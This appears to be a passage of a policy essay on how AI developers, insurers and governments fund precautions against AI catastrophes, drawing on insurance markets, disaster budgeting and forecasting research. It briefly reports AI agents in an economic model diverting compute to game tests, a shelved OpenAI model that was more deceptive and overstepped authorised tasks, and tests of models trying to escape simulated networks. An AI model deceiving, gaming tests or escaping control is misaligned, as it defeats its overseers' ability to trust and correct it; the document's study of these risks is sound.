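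Companies can now buy this kind of cover again. In February, Munich Re (2026) announced a group of insurers at Lloyd's that will sell it and pay out after events such as the World Health Organization declaring an emergency. In Britain, the broker Gallagher offers a policy from £5,000, backed by Munich Re. Munich Re's announcement cites modellers who estimate a nearly one-in-three chance of another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 within ten years, or about 4% a year.

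That figure strongly affects whether the insurance is worth buying. A policy that paid $300 million would be worth an average of $12 million a year if the annual chance of a pandemic were 4%, but only $3 million if pandemics came once a century, as the hotel company's managers seem to have assumed. A company that couldn't choose between those estimates could still buy at $2 million and refuse at $15 million. At $5 million, it would have to decide which estimate to believe, or how much extra it would pay to avoid the worst case.

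## What have AI companies and their insurers done?

AI companies publish so little about their safety budgets that the safety director would struggle to tell her board whether $100 million is a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides three developers' spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate figure for safety.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate is one of the few published, but it covers a single week, leaves out salaries, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

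That figure is also a share of research computing only. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that paid for research, and the week in July was typical, safety work used about $300 million of computing in the quarter, or 3% of the total, compared with the 5% at which the company in Gan's model starts.

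Promises are also hard to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, on research into controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the research team's work, that the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI had disbanded the team earlier that month.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing power would have shrunk as a share of the company's total, because the promise was based on what the company had in 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled every year (You). If its computing power grew as fast, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of what it had three years later. A board that wants its protection to keep up with a growing danger should promise a share of each year's budget.

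In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That figure covers monitoring AI systems, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research, so the two figures don't show which company spends more on safety.

Outsiders have also tried to estimate the effort by counting staff and publications. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of staff and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort companies' publications by title into safety and other topics. But readers can't tell from a title whether the research cost $10,000 or $10 million, and companies may publish a larger share of their safety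 work than of the research that gives them an advantage.

### Who pays when a model is unsafe?

A company may pay for some safety work because its customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency, not the developer, bears the cost.

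The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for travellers. An agency's cost for each sale is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much accidents add, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for security breaches has the same form.

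A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it. That gives the developer a reason to invest even though it is never liable for an accident. But the developer has to share the gain with its customers. Suppose extra training would cost the developer $6 million and save the agencies $10 million. If bargaining gives the developer half of the saving, it earns only $5 million more, so it doesn't do the training.

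The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs can take sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment whether they apply to the developer or its customers, though very strict standards could drive the developer out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak standards could backfire, but their model had no competition between customers.

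Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and the result doesn't carry over to them because of how the bargaining works. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, whichever chatbot it had bought.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies that shared risk. Firms in his model hand computing power to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without writing working software. An agent picks the amount to divert, b, that maximises

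m · Π(A − b) + f(b),

where A is the computing power it controls, Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The more computing power agents divert in total, the likelier a disaster that destroys part of every firm's income. The factor m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for that disaster.

Market prices limit diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. An agent that cares partly about profit then has more reason to do useful work. The shared risk of disaster weakens this effect, because a disaster would destroy profits but not affect test scores. As a disaster becomes more likely, m falls, useful work is worth less to the agents, and they divert more. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level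 of diversion.

Investors know about the disaster, but each treats its probability as fixed because one firm's agents barely change it. Suppose the disaster would cost 100 firms $1 billion each, and one of them could spend $5 million to lower the disaster's probability by 0.1 percentage points. No firm would spend this on its own, because it would cut its own expected loss by only $1 million, even though it would cut the combined expected loss of all 100 firms by $100 million.

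Under the conditions Pinter sets out, firms in a one-industry economy install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. In his example with two industries, one industry has too little AI. He also finds that spending more on checking their agents doesn't necessarily make people better off. If all firms do it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Firms can help by moving money from extra AI capacity to checking, provided they do it together.

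Pinter prompted leading AI models for plausible values to use in his own model. Their central estimates implied little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk for now, but their worst-case estimates implied much larger losses. These estimates are guesses, and Pinter treats them as exploratory.

The safety director could use an ordinary sales estimate to justify the part of her programme that customers will pay for. She needs another argument for the part that protects everyone else. A hedge argument can persuade her board that the danger is worth reducing, but most of the benefit will still go to people who don't own shares in the company.

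### Insurers are backing away

Insurers could make developers bear more of that cost by charging careless companies higher premiums. Most seem to be preparing to avoid the risk instead. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in September 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions this year.

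Many businesses still have cover, because insurers wrote most of today's standard policies before generative AI became common. The approvals let insurers withdraw that cover when the policies come up for renewal.

CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that an insurer can't see which AI models a client uses, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. This fits what reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues, who found them more willing to insure a disputed risk than one they suspected a client of hiding. Insurers also lack records of how often AI causes losses, and they worry that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

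A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, and some ask clients how they manage their AI before insuring them. But their policies pay at most $25–50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, although Semafor says the figure is disputed. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI risks, that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, of which OpenAI's cover would pay about 0.3%.

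In one sense the insurers have hedged, since they excluded losses whose size they couldn't estimate rather than wait for a forecast. But an exclusion costs an insurer only some premiums and leaves the loss with the client, so it is weak evidence that a company would pay to make AI safer.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warned on 26 October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The warning appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance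 Capacity* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's financial exposure is more ordinary. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the company has given indemnities (promises to cover other people's losses) with no upper limit. Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Anthropic's S-1 filing contains parts of a hedge argument. It warns investors that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had made a forecast. He gave his estimate of the extinction risk in support of a researcher who had resigned and accused the company of racing towards superintelligence. Anthropic responded by pointing to its safeguards, according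 to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Listing risks in a share prospectus is not the same as spending on safety, and companies do it partly to protect themselves from investors who might sue later. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic tells the public little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Models of AI races would predict this reluctance to slow down alone.

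Anthropic has made some commitments that most companies haven't. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. It also says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests show that it should, and it warns investors that this could hurt its competitive position.

*Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup* says that large developers may not need much outside insurance and that they know far more about their own risks than an insurer could. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's available funds at $131 billion, which is more than AIUC's estimate of the direct damage from a catastrophe, though Anthropic has also committed about $800 billion to future computing. Anthropic's shareholders would have to pay for a $20 billion accident themselves, so its board has a stronger financial reason to prevent one than the board of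 a company that the accident would bankrupt.

### An insurer that developers own

Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). Because members would have their own money at stake in each other's accidents, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he works for AIUC, which has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

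The idea has precedents. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick, as Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts. American nuclear operators are a closer match, because each must contribute money after a major accident at any operator's plant. Reddy argues that this is partly why they created an industry body to raise safety standards.

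Sharing losses can also make a company less careful. The safety director's $100 million programme is worth $200 million, and her company gains all of that if it is uninsured and rich enough to pay for the accident. In a mutual with five equal members, it would gain only $40 million, because the other four would pay most of the claim. Its board would then reject the programme unless the mutual required it or charged careless members more. The other four would have good reason to insist, since they would gain the remaining $160 million.

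Developers with $100 billion in the bank may see no reason to join a mutual insurer. A proposal published by Lawfare could change that by making developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that a single company can't pay for. It copies the state schemes that step in when an insurer fails. Developers might then set up mutuals to manage the shared liability. Many of the largest American law firms have set up mutuals, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Governments could also require liability insurance, as nearly every American state does for cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports this, arguing that customer demand is too weak to produce enough safety. Car insurers fund crash-test ratings because they have to cover the cost of crashes.

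No payout can compensate for the largest harms, however. Money can rebuild a power grid but can't replace the people who died when it failed, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. A mutual would save an expected $1 billion by halving a 10% chance of a $20 billion claim, but it would save nothing in claims by removing a 1% chance of extinction. If it were run purely to limit its payouts, it would therefore reduce the risk of extinction only where the same precautions also prevented smaller accidents.

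Supporters can reply that the standards and shared research matter more than the payout. In that case the mutual is mainly a form of self-protection, and its value depends on how well its rules work.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for losses that ordinary insurers can't handle. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer that investors considered reckless would have to offer them more interest, so the bonds could push it towards tougher safety standards. A developer may be able to buy this protection without a forecast, but investors have to judge how likely the disaster is in order to decide how much interest to demand.

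### Why OpenAI shelved a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

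OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is the clearest recent case of a developer making a sacrifice for safety. Advocates of hedging could cite it in support, since nobody had proved that the model would cause a disaster or publicly estimated how likely one was. But OpenAI acted on a specific fault it had found by testing that model, rather than on a general sense that AI is becoming more dangerous.

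The decision doesn't show that a forecast of catastrophe would lead a company to act. Advocates of forecasting could call a failed test a kind of prediction, since it suggests how the model would behave in use. But that prediction is much narrower than a 10% chance of extinction, and OpenAI could check it by running more tests.

Commercial motives could also explain the delay. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it cared only about sales. The delay may also have done little commercial harm, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

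Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models in August, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. Both companies knew the public arguments about AI risk, so those arguments alone can't explain why only one of them paused.

A company would provide better evidence for the hedge argument if it held back a model that had passed its tests, or greatly increased its safety budget before anything had gone wrong. Changing its budget after raising its estimate of the risk would be better evidence for the forecast argument.

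Companies may act more readily on a measured failure because they can do so without agreeing about the risk. Suppose 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones fail a test. After a failure, an executive who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to 31%, while a colleague who had put it at 1% should raise it to only about 4%. They still disagree widely, but if they have already agreed not to sell a model that fails, they don't need to decide who is right.

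Someone has to pay for the tests and set the pass mark before the results are in, when a company has no failure to point to. The hedge argument suits that decision because the tests cost little compared with a launch and their results can change what the company does. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company was willing to act on its standard, but it doesn't show which argument persuaded OpenAI to adopt one.

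## Do governments budget for risks of unknown size?

When a loss is too big for a company or its insurer, a government often pays for it. Governments can't forecast most of these losses either, but they set money aside for some of them. Precautionary budgeting means committing money before a disaster whose timing or size nobody can predict. It usually takes the form of a reserve, a stockpile, a standing agency or finance arranged in advance. Officials can choose the size of each without forecasting the loss.

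A contingency reserve is money a government can spend once a disaster happens. Officials often base its size on past disaster spending. A 2011 American law, for example, let Congress exceed its spending limits to fund disaster relief, by an amount based on the previous ten years' average, excluding the highest and lowest years. Officials size a stockpile for a scenario. In 2005, American health officials planned to hold enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population in a flu pandemic, without saying how likely one was. A standing agency usually gets roughly what it got last year, adjusted for the work its managers expect. Pre-arranged finance is a promise to pay after a disaster under agreed rules, so the main decision is how much of the loss the government will take on.

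An AI reserve based on the average of past costs would hold almost nothing, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The scenario method works better for AI. For example, a government could decide that it wants enough staff and computing power to test every leading model before release, then calculate what that would cost.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians have little reason to spend money on prevention if voters don't care about it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined how the president's party did in each American county when federal disaster spending there rose or fell, after allowing for national swings. They covered the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

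Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, or roughly $27,000 per additional vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

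Yet preparedness seemed to be an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented an average of $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. They point out that the next project may do less good than the ones the government has already chosen. The one-cycle estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent.

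Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found a similar pattern among French mayors. Prevention plans protected town budgets when disaster struck, but voters didn't reward the mayors for them.

Surveys suggest that voters want disaster prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should put prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Voters also approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness held between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

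Both sets of results could be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, whereas real voters are more likely to see relief than prevention on the news. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about relief than preparedness.

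Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, however. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters rewarded even the largest preparedness projects, which should be the easiest to notice. They also found that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that helped everyone, such as clearing debris. AI safety research doesn't pay voters directly, so on this evidence it would be a poor way to win votes even if it worked.

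Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate nine reasons for putting prevention first. The most persuasive was that disasters cause enormous losses and "we must do what we can" to prevent them. This is encouraging for hedge advocates because that reason includes no estimate of how likely a disaster is. It was also the most persuasive reason for relief, though people found it less convincing there.

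A higher estimate of the risk may do little to win support. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people who thought a disaster was more likely in their own county were not significantly more willing to pay for preparedness, and neither were people who had lived through one. But when the survey randomly varied the stated effectiveness and cost of a measure, support rose for measures described as more effective or less expensive. If AI is similar, the safety director should spend less time defending her 10% and more time explaining what her programme would prevent.

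### Pandemics

In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Bird flu had killed dozens of people in Asia but wasn't spreading easily between humans. Bush said scientists couldn't tell when or where the next pandemic would strike, or how bad it would be, but most of them expected one eventually. His officials offered scenarios ranging from about 200,000 to 1.9 million American deaths, without attaching probabilities. This was a hedge argument, and Congress approved about $6.1 billion within eight months. The argument wasn't the only reason, because the request came two months after Hurricane Katrina, when no politician wanted to look unprepared.

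One successful request had paid for a stockpile but didn't guarantee that later governments would keep funding it. The government handed out tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. By March 2020 the national stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

The United States then spent trillions of dollars on Covid-19 relief, but much less on preventing the next pandemic. President Biden proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021 and asked for $88 billion over five years the following March, but Congress passed neither. Covid-19 was the worst pandemic in a century and cost America nearly 4% of GDP, the figure Jones uses as his benchmark for AI. Since even that didn't secure the money, advocates shouldn't assume that an AI disaster would produce a large safety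 budget.

People judged preparedness by whichever pandemic came next. Swine flu turned out milder than many had feared, and British MPs later questioned the £424 million their government had spent on the antiviral drug Tamiflu. After Covid-19, politicians in both countries were criticised for having prepared too little. But a stockpile that goes unused in a mild pandemic may still have been worth buying.

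### Asteroids

Forecasts of asteroid impacts have been much better. Astronomers can estimate how often objects of each size hit the Earth, and in 2003 a NASA team used such estimates to compare the costs and benefits of searching for smaller objects. The team recommended finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across. Congress made this a legal target in 2005, with a deadline of 2020.

NASA told Congress in 2007 that it couldn't afford a new programme to meet the target. In 2009 it was spending only about $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids, and by 2012 the budget had risen to $20 million. In February 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. Two months later the White House asked for another increase, though it also wanted better surveys for a planned mission to an asteroid. The budget reached $40 million in 2014. By the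 2020 deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half of the target objects.

A good forecast helped Congress decide what to aim for, but it wasn't enough to secure the money. Visible events seem to have helped more. NASA's original goal, to find 90% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, dates from 1998, four years after the world watched fragments of a comet crash into Jupiter.

NASA's asteroid search has an advantage over most precautions because NASA can count the asteroids it finds. NASA can also test its defences. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into the moon of a harmless asteroid, in a mission that cost about $325 million. The goal was to change the moon's orbital period by at least 73 seconds, and the impact changed it by about half an hour. NASA didn't have to wait for a real threat to show that the method worked. AI developers can similarly test safeguards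 on a model that tries to escape from a simulated network, but it is less clear that safeguards that work on today's models will work on more capable ones.

### The year-2000 computer repairs

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew the cause and exactly when the problem would occur, and they could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. But they didn't know how far failures would spread from one system to another.

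Governments and companies spent heavily on Y2K repairs. The US federal government spent about $8.5 billion, including $3.35 billion in emergency money that Congress set aside in October 1998. The Commerce Department estimated the national cost at about $100 billion. Governments and companies spent this money in response to a specific forecast, although it predicted the date and cause of the failures rather than the amount of damage. The fixed deadline also meant that nobody could put the work off until next year's budget, as many companies did with pandemic insurance.

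Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and had few serious problems, which suggested that America had overspent. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on old computers, had started late enough to learn from others, and used foreign software that someone else had already fixed. In its final report, the US Senate's special committee on the Year 2000 problem concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis.

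Engineers found real faults, so the Y2K repairs clearly prevented some failures, but this doesn't prove that every dollar was necessary. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs. An AI safety programme would have the same difficulty, and with no end date for the danger, its critics could ask every year why the disaster still hadn't come.

### Estimating the cost of attacks that haven't happened

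The American government already makes companies estimate the cost of disasters that have never occurred. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and shares the losses with them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, the programme was meant to last three years and give insurers time to gather data. Congress has renewed it four times, most recently until the end of 2027.

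The U.S. Terrorism Risk Insurance Program is pre-arranged finance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains the rules. After an attack that costs insurers more than $200 million in total, each insurer pays a deductible equal to a fifth of its previous year's relevant premiums. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and it can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Payments stop once total losses reach $100 billion. Congress could write these rules without knowing how likely an attack was.

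Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. So every year since 2017, the U.S. Department of the Treasury has described an imaginary attack, including the place, the casualties and the damage, and asked insurers what they would have to pay. The smallest insurers are exempt. The Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) appeared on 25 March and required answers by 15 May, which gave insurers about seven weeks to respond.

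In 2025 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate losses from a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey, and their estimates added up to about $1.5 billion. In 2026 it asked about a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Those estimates added up to about $14.6 billion, almost nine tenths of it from cyber losses, and the government's initial share would be about $4.8 billion.

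Insurers can estimate the loss in either attack scenario without estimating how likely the attack is. Someone who wants to justify a precaution can use that loss to calculate how likely the attack must be for the precaution to break even. Suppose a security programme costs $100 million a year and would cut the insured losses from an Ashburn-style attack by a tenth, or about $1.5 billion. The programme pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above about 7% a year.

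The Treasury also uses a computer model that estimates probabilities. In a simulation of ransomware attacks through an email provider on the customers of 23 small insurers, losses were about $52 million in a one-in-20-year case and over $1.7 billion in a one-in-1,000-year case. These figures depend on assumptions about how often such attacks succeed, even though they look more complete than the answers about Ashburn.

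In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (August 2026) proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. He describes the terrorism version as making insurers "price" attacks, although the law doesn't set a price for cover and the Treasury asks only about losses from its imaginary attacks. The idea suits a hedge argument well because it would give a government several detailed examples of how much damage AI could do, and experts who disagree about P(doom) could still agree on the cost of a particular blackout.

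The exercise would need some changes to work for AI. Insurers can add up their terrorism losses because the law requires them to offer terrorism cover, but many are now excluding AI from their policies. An insurer that has excluded AI could truthfully report no losses from an AI accident that cost its clients billions. The Treasury would have to ask about total damage as well as insured losses.

The exercise would also have to cover liability claims. The Treasury has left these out of every hypothetical attack except the one in 2020, because insurers can't easily predict who would sue whom after an attack by a third party. After an AI accident, many of the largest claims might be against the developer. Even with these changes, the exercise would be useful only for disasters short of extinction.

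### How officials react to unknown odds

Even with a good estimate of the damage, officials have to make decisions without knowing the odds. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested attitudes to unknown odds among 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Of these, 43 were climate negotiators, and most of the others came from charities, universities and companies.

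Each person could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. Berger and Bosetti offered a choice between this urn and each of three others:

| The other urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Didn't mind | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mixture | 58% | 28% | 15% |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 51% | 29% | 20% |
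| A coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 30% | 51% | 19% |

Most people preferred an urn whose mixture they knew, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Under standard theory, they should have had no preference. They could bet on either colour, so someone with no reason to expect more of one than the other had an even chance with every urn. In a similar test, 70% of 189 Italian university students preferred the known mixture.

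The coin-toss urn helps rule out poor arithmetic as the explanation. Nearly half of the people who avoided the unknown mixture were indifferent to the coin toss, so they could work out that the odds were even. They disliked not being told the odds. Their reaction to the disputed urn is the most relevant to AI, where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree almost as completely as the two imaginary experts.

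Officials who dislike unknown odds won't necessarily spend more on AI safety. The bets offered no way to pay for protection, and ambiguity aversion can count against a safety programme if nobody knows how well it will work. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues tested something closer to a public budget in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*. Their 1,500 participants, in Spain, were in groups that had to contribute enough money between them to succeed. One theory of ambiguity aversion predicts that people will give more when they don't know the odds, but on average not knowing the odds made no difference to how much they gave.

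Berger and Bosetti's experiment also had small stakes, and only one person in 50 played for real money. A minister deciding on a budget has to consider colleagues, voters and a finance ministry. The results make it plausible that officials would listen to an argument based on uncertainty, but they are weak evidence that the argument would change what officials spend.

### What governments pay for AI safety

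Britain has been among the largest public funders of AI safety testing. In 2023 it put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then the institute had about £66 million a year, which is roughly £1 per person in Britain and slightly less than the safety director wants for a single company. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, about a ten-thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones thought was straightforward to justify.

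Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued for the AI Safety Institute almost purely as a hedge when he announced it in October 2023. He said that some experts thought the most extreme risks would never materialise and that people shouldn't lose sleep over them. But however uncertain the risks were, he said the consequences would be incredibly serious if they materialised. The institute described its mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. A government can pursue that goal without a forecast, and testing AI models is a cheap way to do so.

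The American institute has had less stable support. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competition with foreign AI. Much of its work can continue under these priorities, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful to people concerned about either extinction or threats from China. Advocates may keep a budget more easily if several groups want the same tests for different reasons.

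Lawmakers can also accept the case for precaution and still reject a particular measure. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

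A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers justified it by warning of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, without estimating how likely any of these were. To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability, so California legislated for catastrophic risk without settling the argument over its size.

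## Do people trust a range more than a single number?

California's lawmakers gave no estimate of the risk, but many advocates want to give one. The safety director could give her board a point forecast, such as a 10% chance of a serious accident, or a range forecast, such as a chance between 1% and 30%. A range may sound evasive, but a single date or amount will almost certainly turn out to be wrong, and people may trust her less when it does.

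Much of the best evidence on this choice comes from central banks, which publish inflation forecasts several times a year and regularly miss.

### What a miss does to a forecaster's influence

*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper from July, tested both formats before and after a forecast missed. Participants saw 12 years of inflation figures for an imaginary economy, along with its central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years. Some then saw the bank's own point forecast, while others saw a fan chart, which surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands of likely outcomes. Next they learned the first year's actual inflation, which the researchers had randomly set above or below the bank's forecast, by a little or a lot. Finally, they saw an updated forecast in the same format as before. They could revise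 their predictions at every stage and earned more money for accurate ones.

The study probably had about 800 participants in the UK. The abstract gives the sample as 1,600 people, but the paper also describes these as 1,600 observations, and everyone went through the experiment twice, once with each format.

The researchers measured the bank's influence by how close people's predictions were to its forecast. Before people saw the forecast, 65% of their predictions for the final year were within half a percentage point of it. That share rose to 90% after they saw it, fell back to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update.

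The next table compares the two formats. A negative number means people who saw a fan chart stayed closer to the bank's forecast than people who saw a point forecast. An "unlucky" miss takes inflation further from where the bank expects it to end up.

| Stage | Difference in average distance from the bank's forecast, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the first forecast | +0.03 |
| After a miss of any kind | −0.01 (not significant) |
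| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.25 |
| After the update that followed a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.04 (not significant) |

The point forecast had a small advantage at first, but after the worst kind of miss, people who had seen one moved about 0.29 points further from the bank than after other misses. The fan chart prevented most of this extra movement. McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an "insurance policy" for the forecaster's reputation. A chart covering 70% of likely outcomes protected the bank about as well as one covering 90%.

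Across all the misses in McMahon and colleagues' experiment, the fan chart's average benefit was 0.01 points, less than the 0.03 points lost at the start by using it. That makes the chart less worthwhile than they suggest, since they think its expected benefit probably outweighs the initial loss even if large unlucky misses are only occasional. A fan chart makes sense for a forecaster who is particularly afraid of a bad miss, but one who cares equally about all misses has little reason to use it.

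The protection also didn't clearly last. The paper's conclusion says it persisted after the update, but by then the difference between the formats was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers note that in real life people might stop listening to a forecaster after a badly wrong forecast and never see the update, whereas their participants had a financial reason to keep paying attention.

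An earlier part of the study suggests why point forecasts are fragile. The researchers showed six kinds of forecast to 300 members of the public and 75 experts, such as central bank staff and financial journalists. Both groups found the point forecast easiest to understand. A point forecast contains no information about uncertainty, but when the researchers asked the public how much uncertainty it showed, half said there was little. The other half correctly said they couldn't tell. People who think a point forecast shows little uncertainty are likely to be more surprised when it is wrong.

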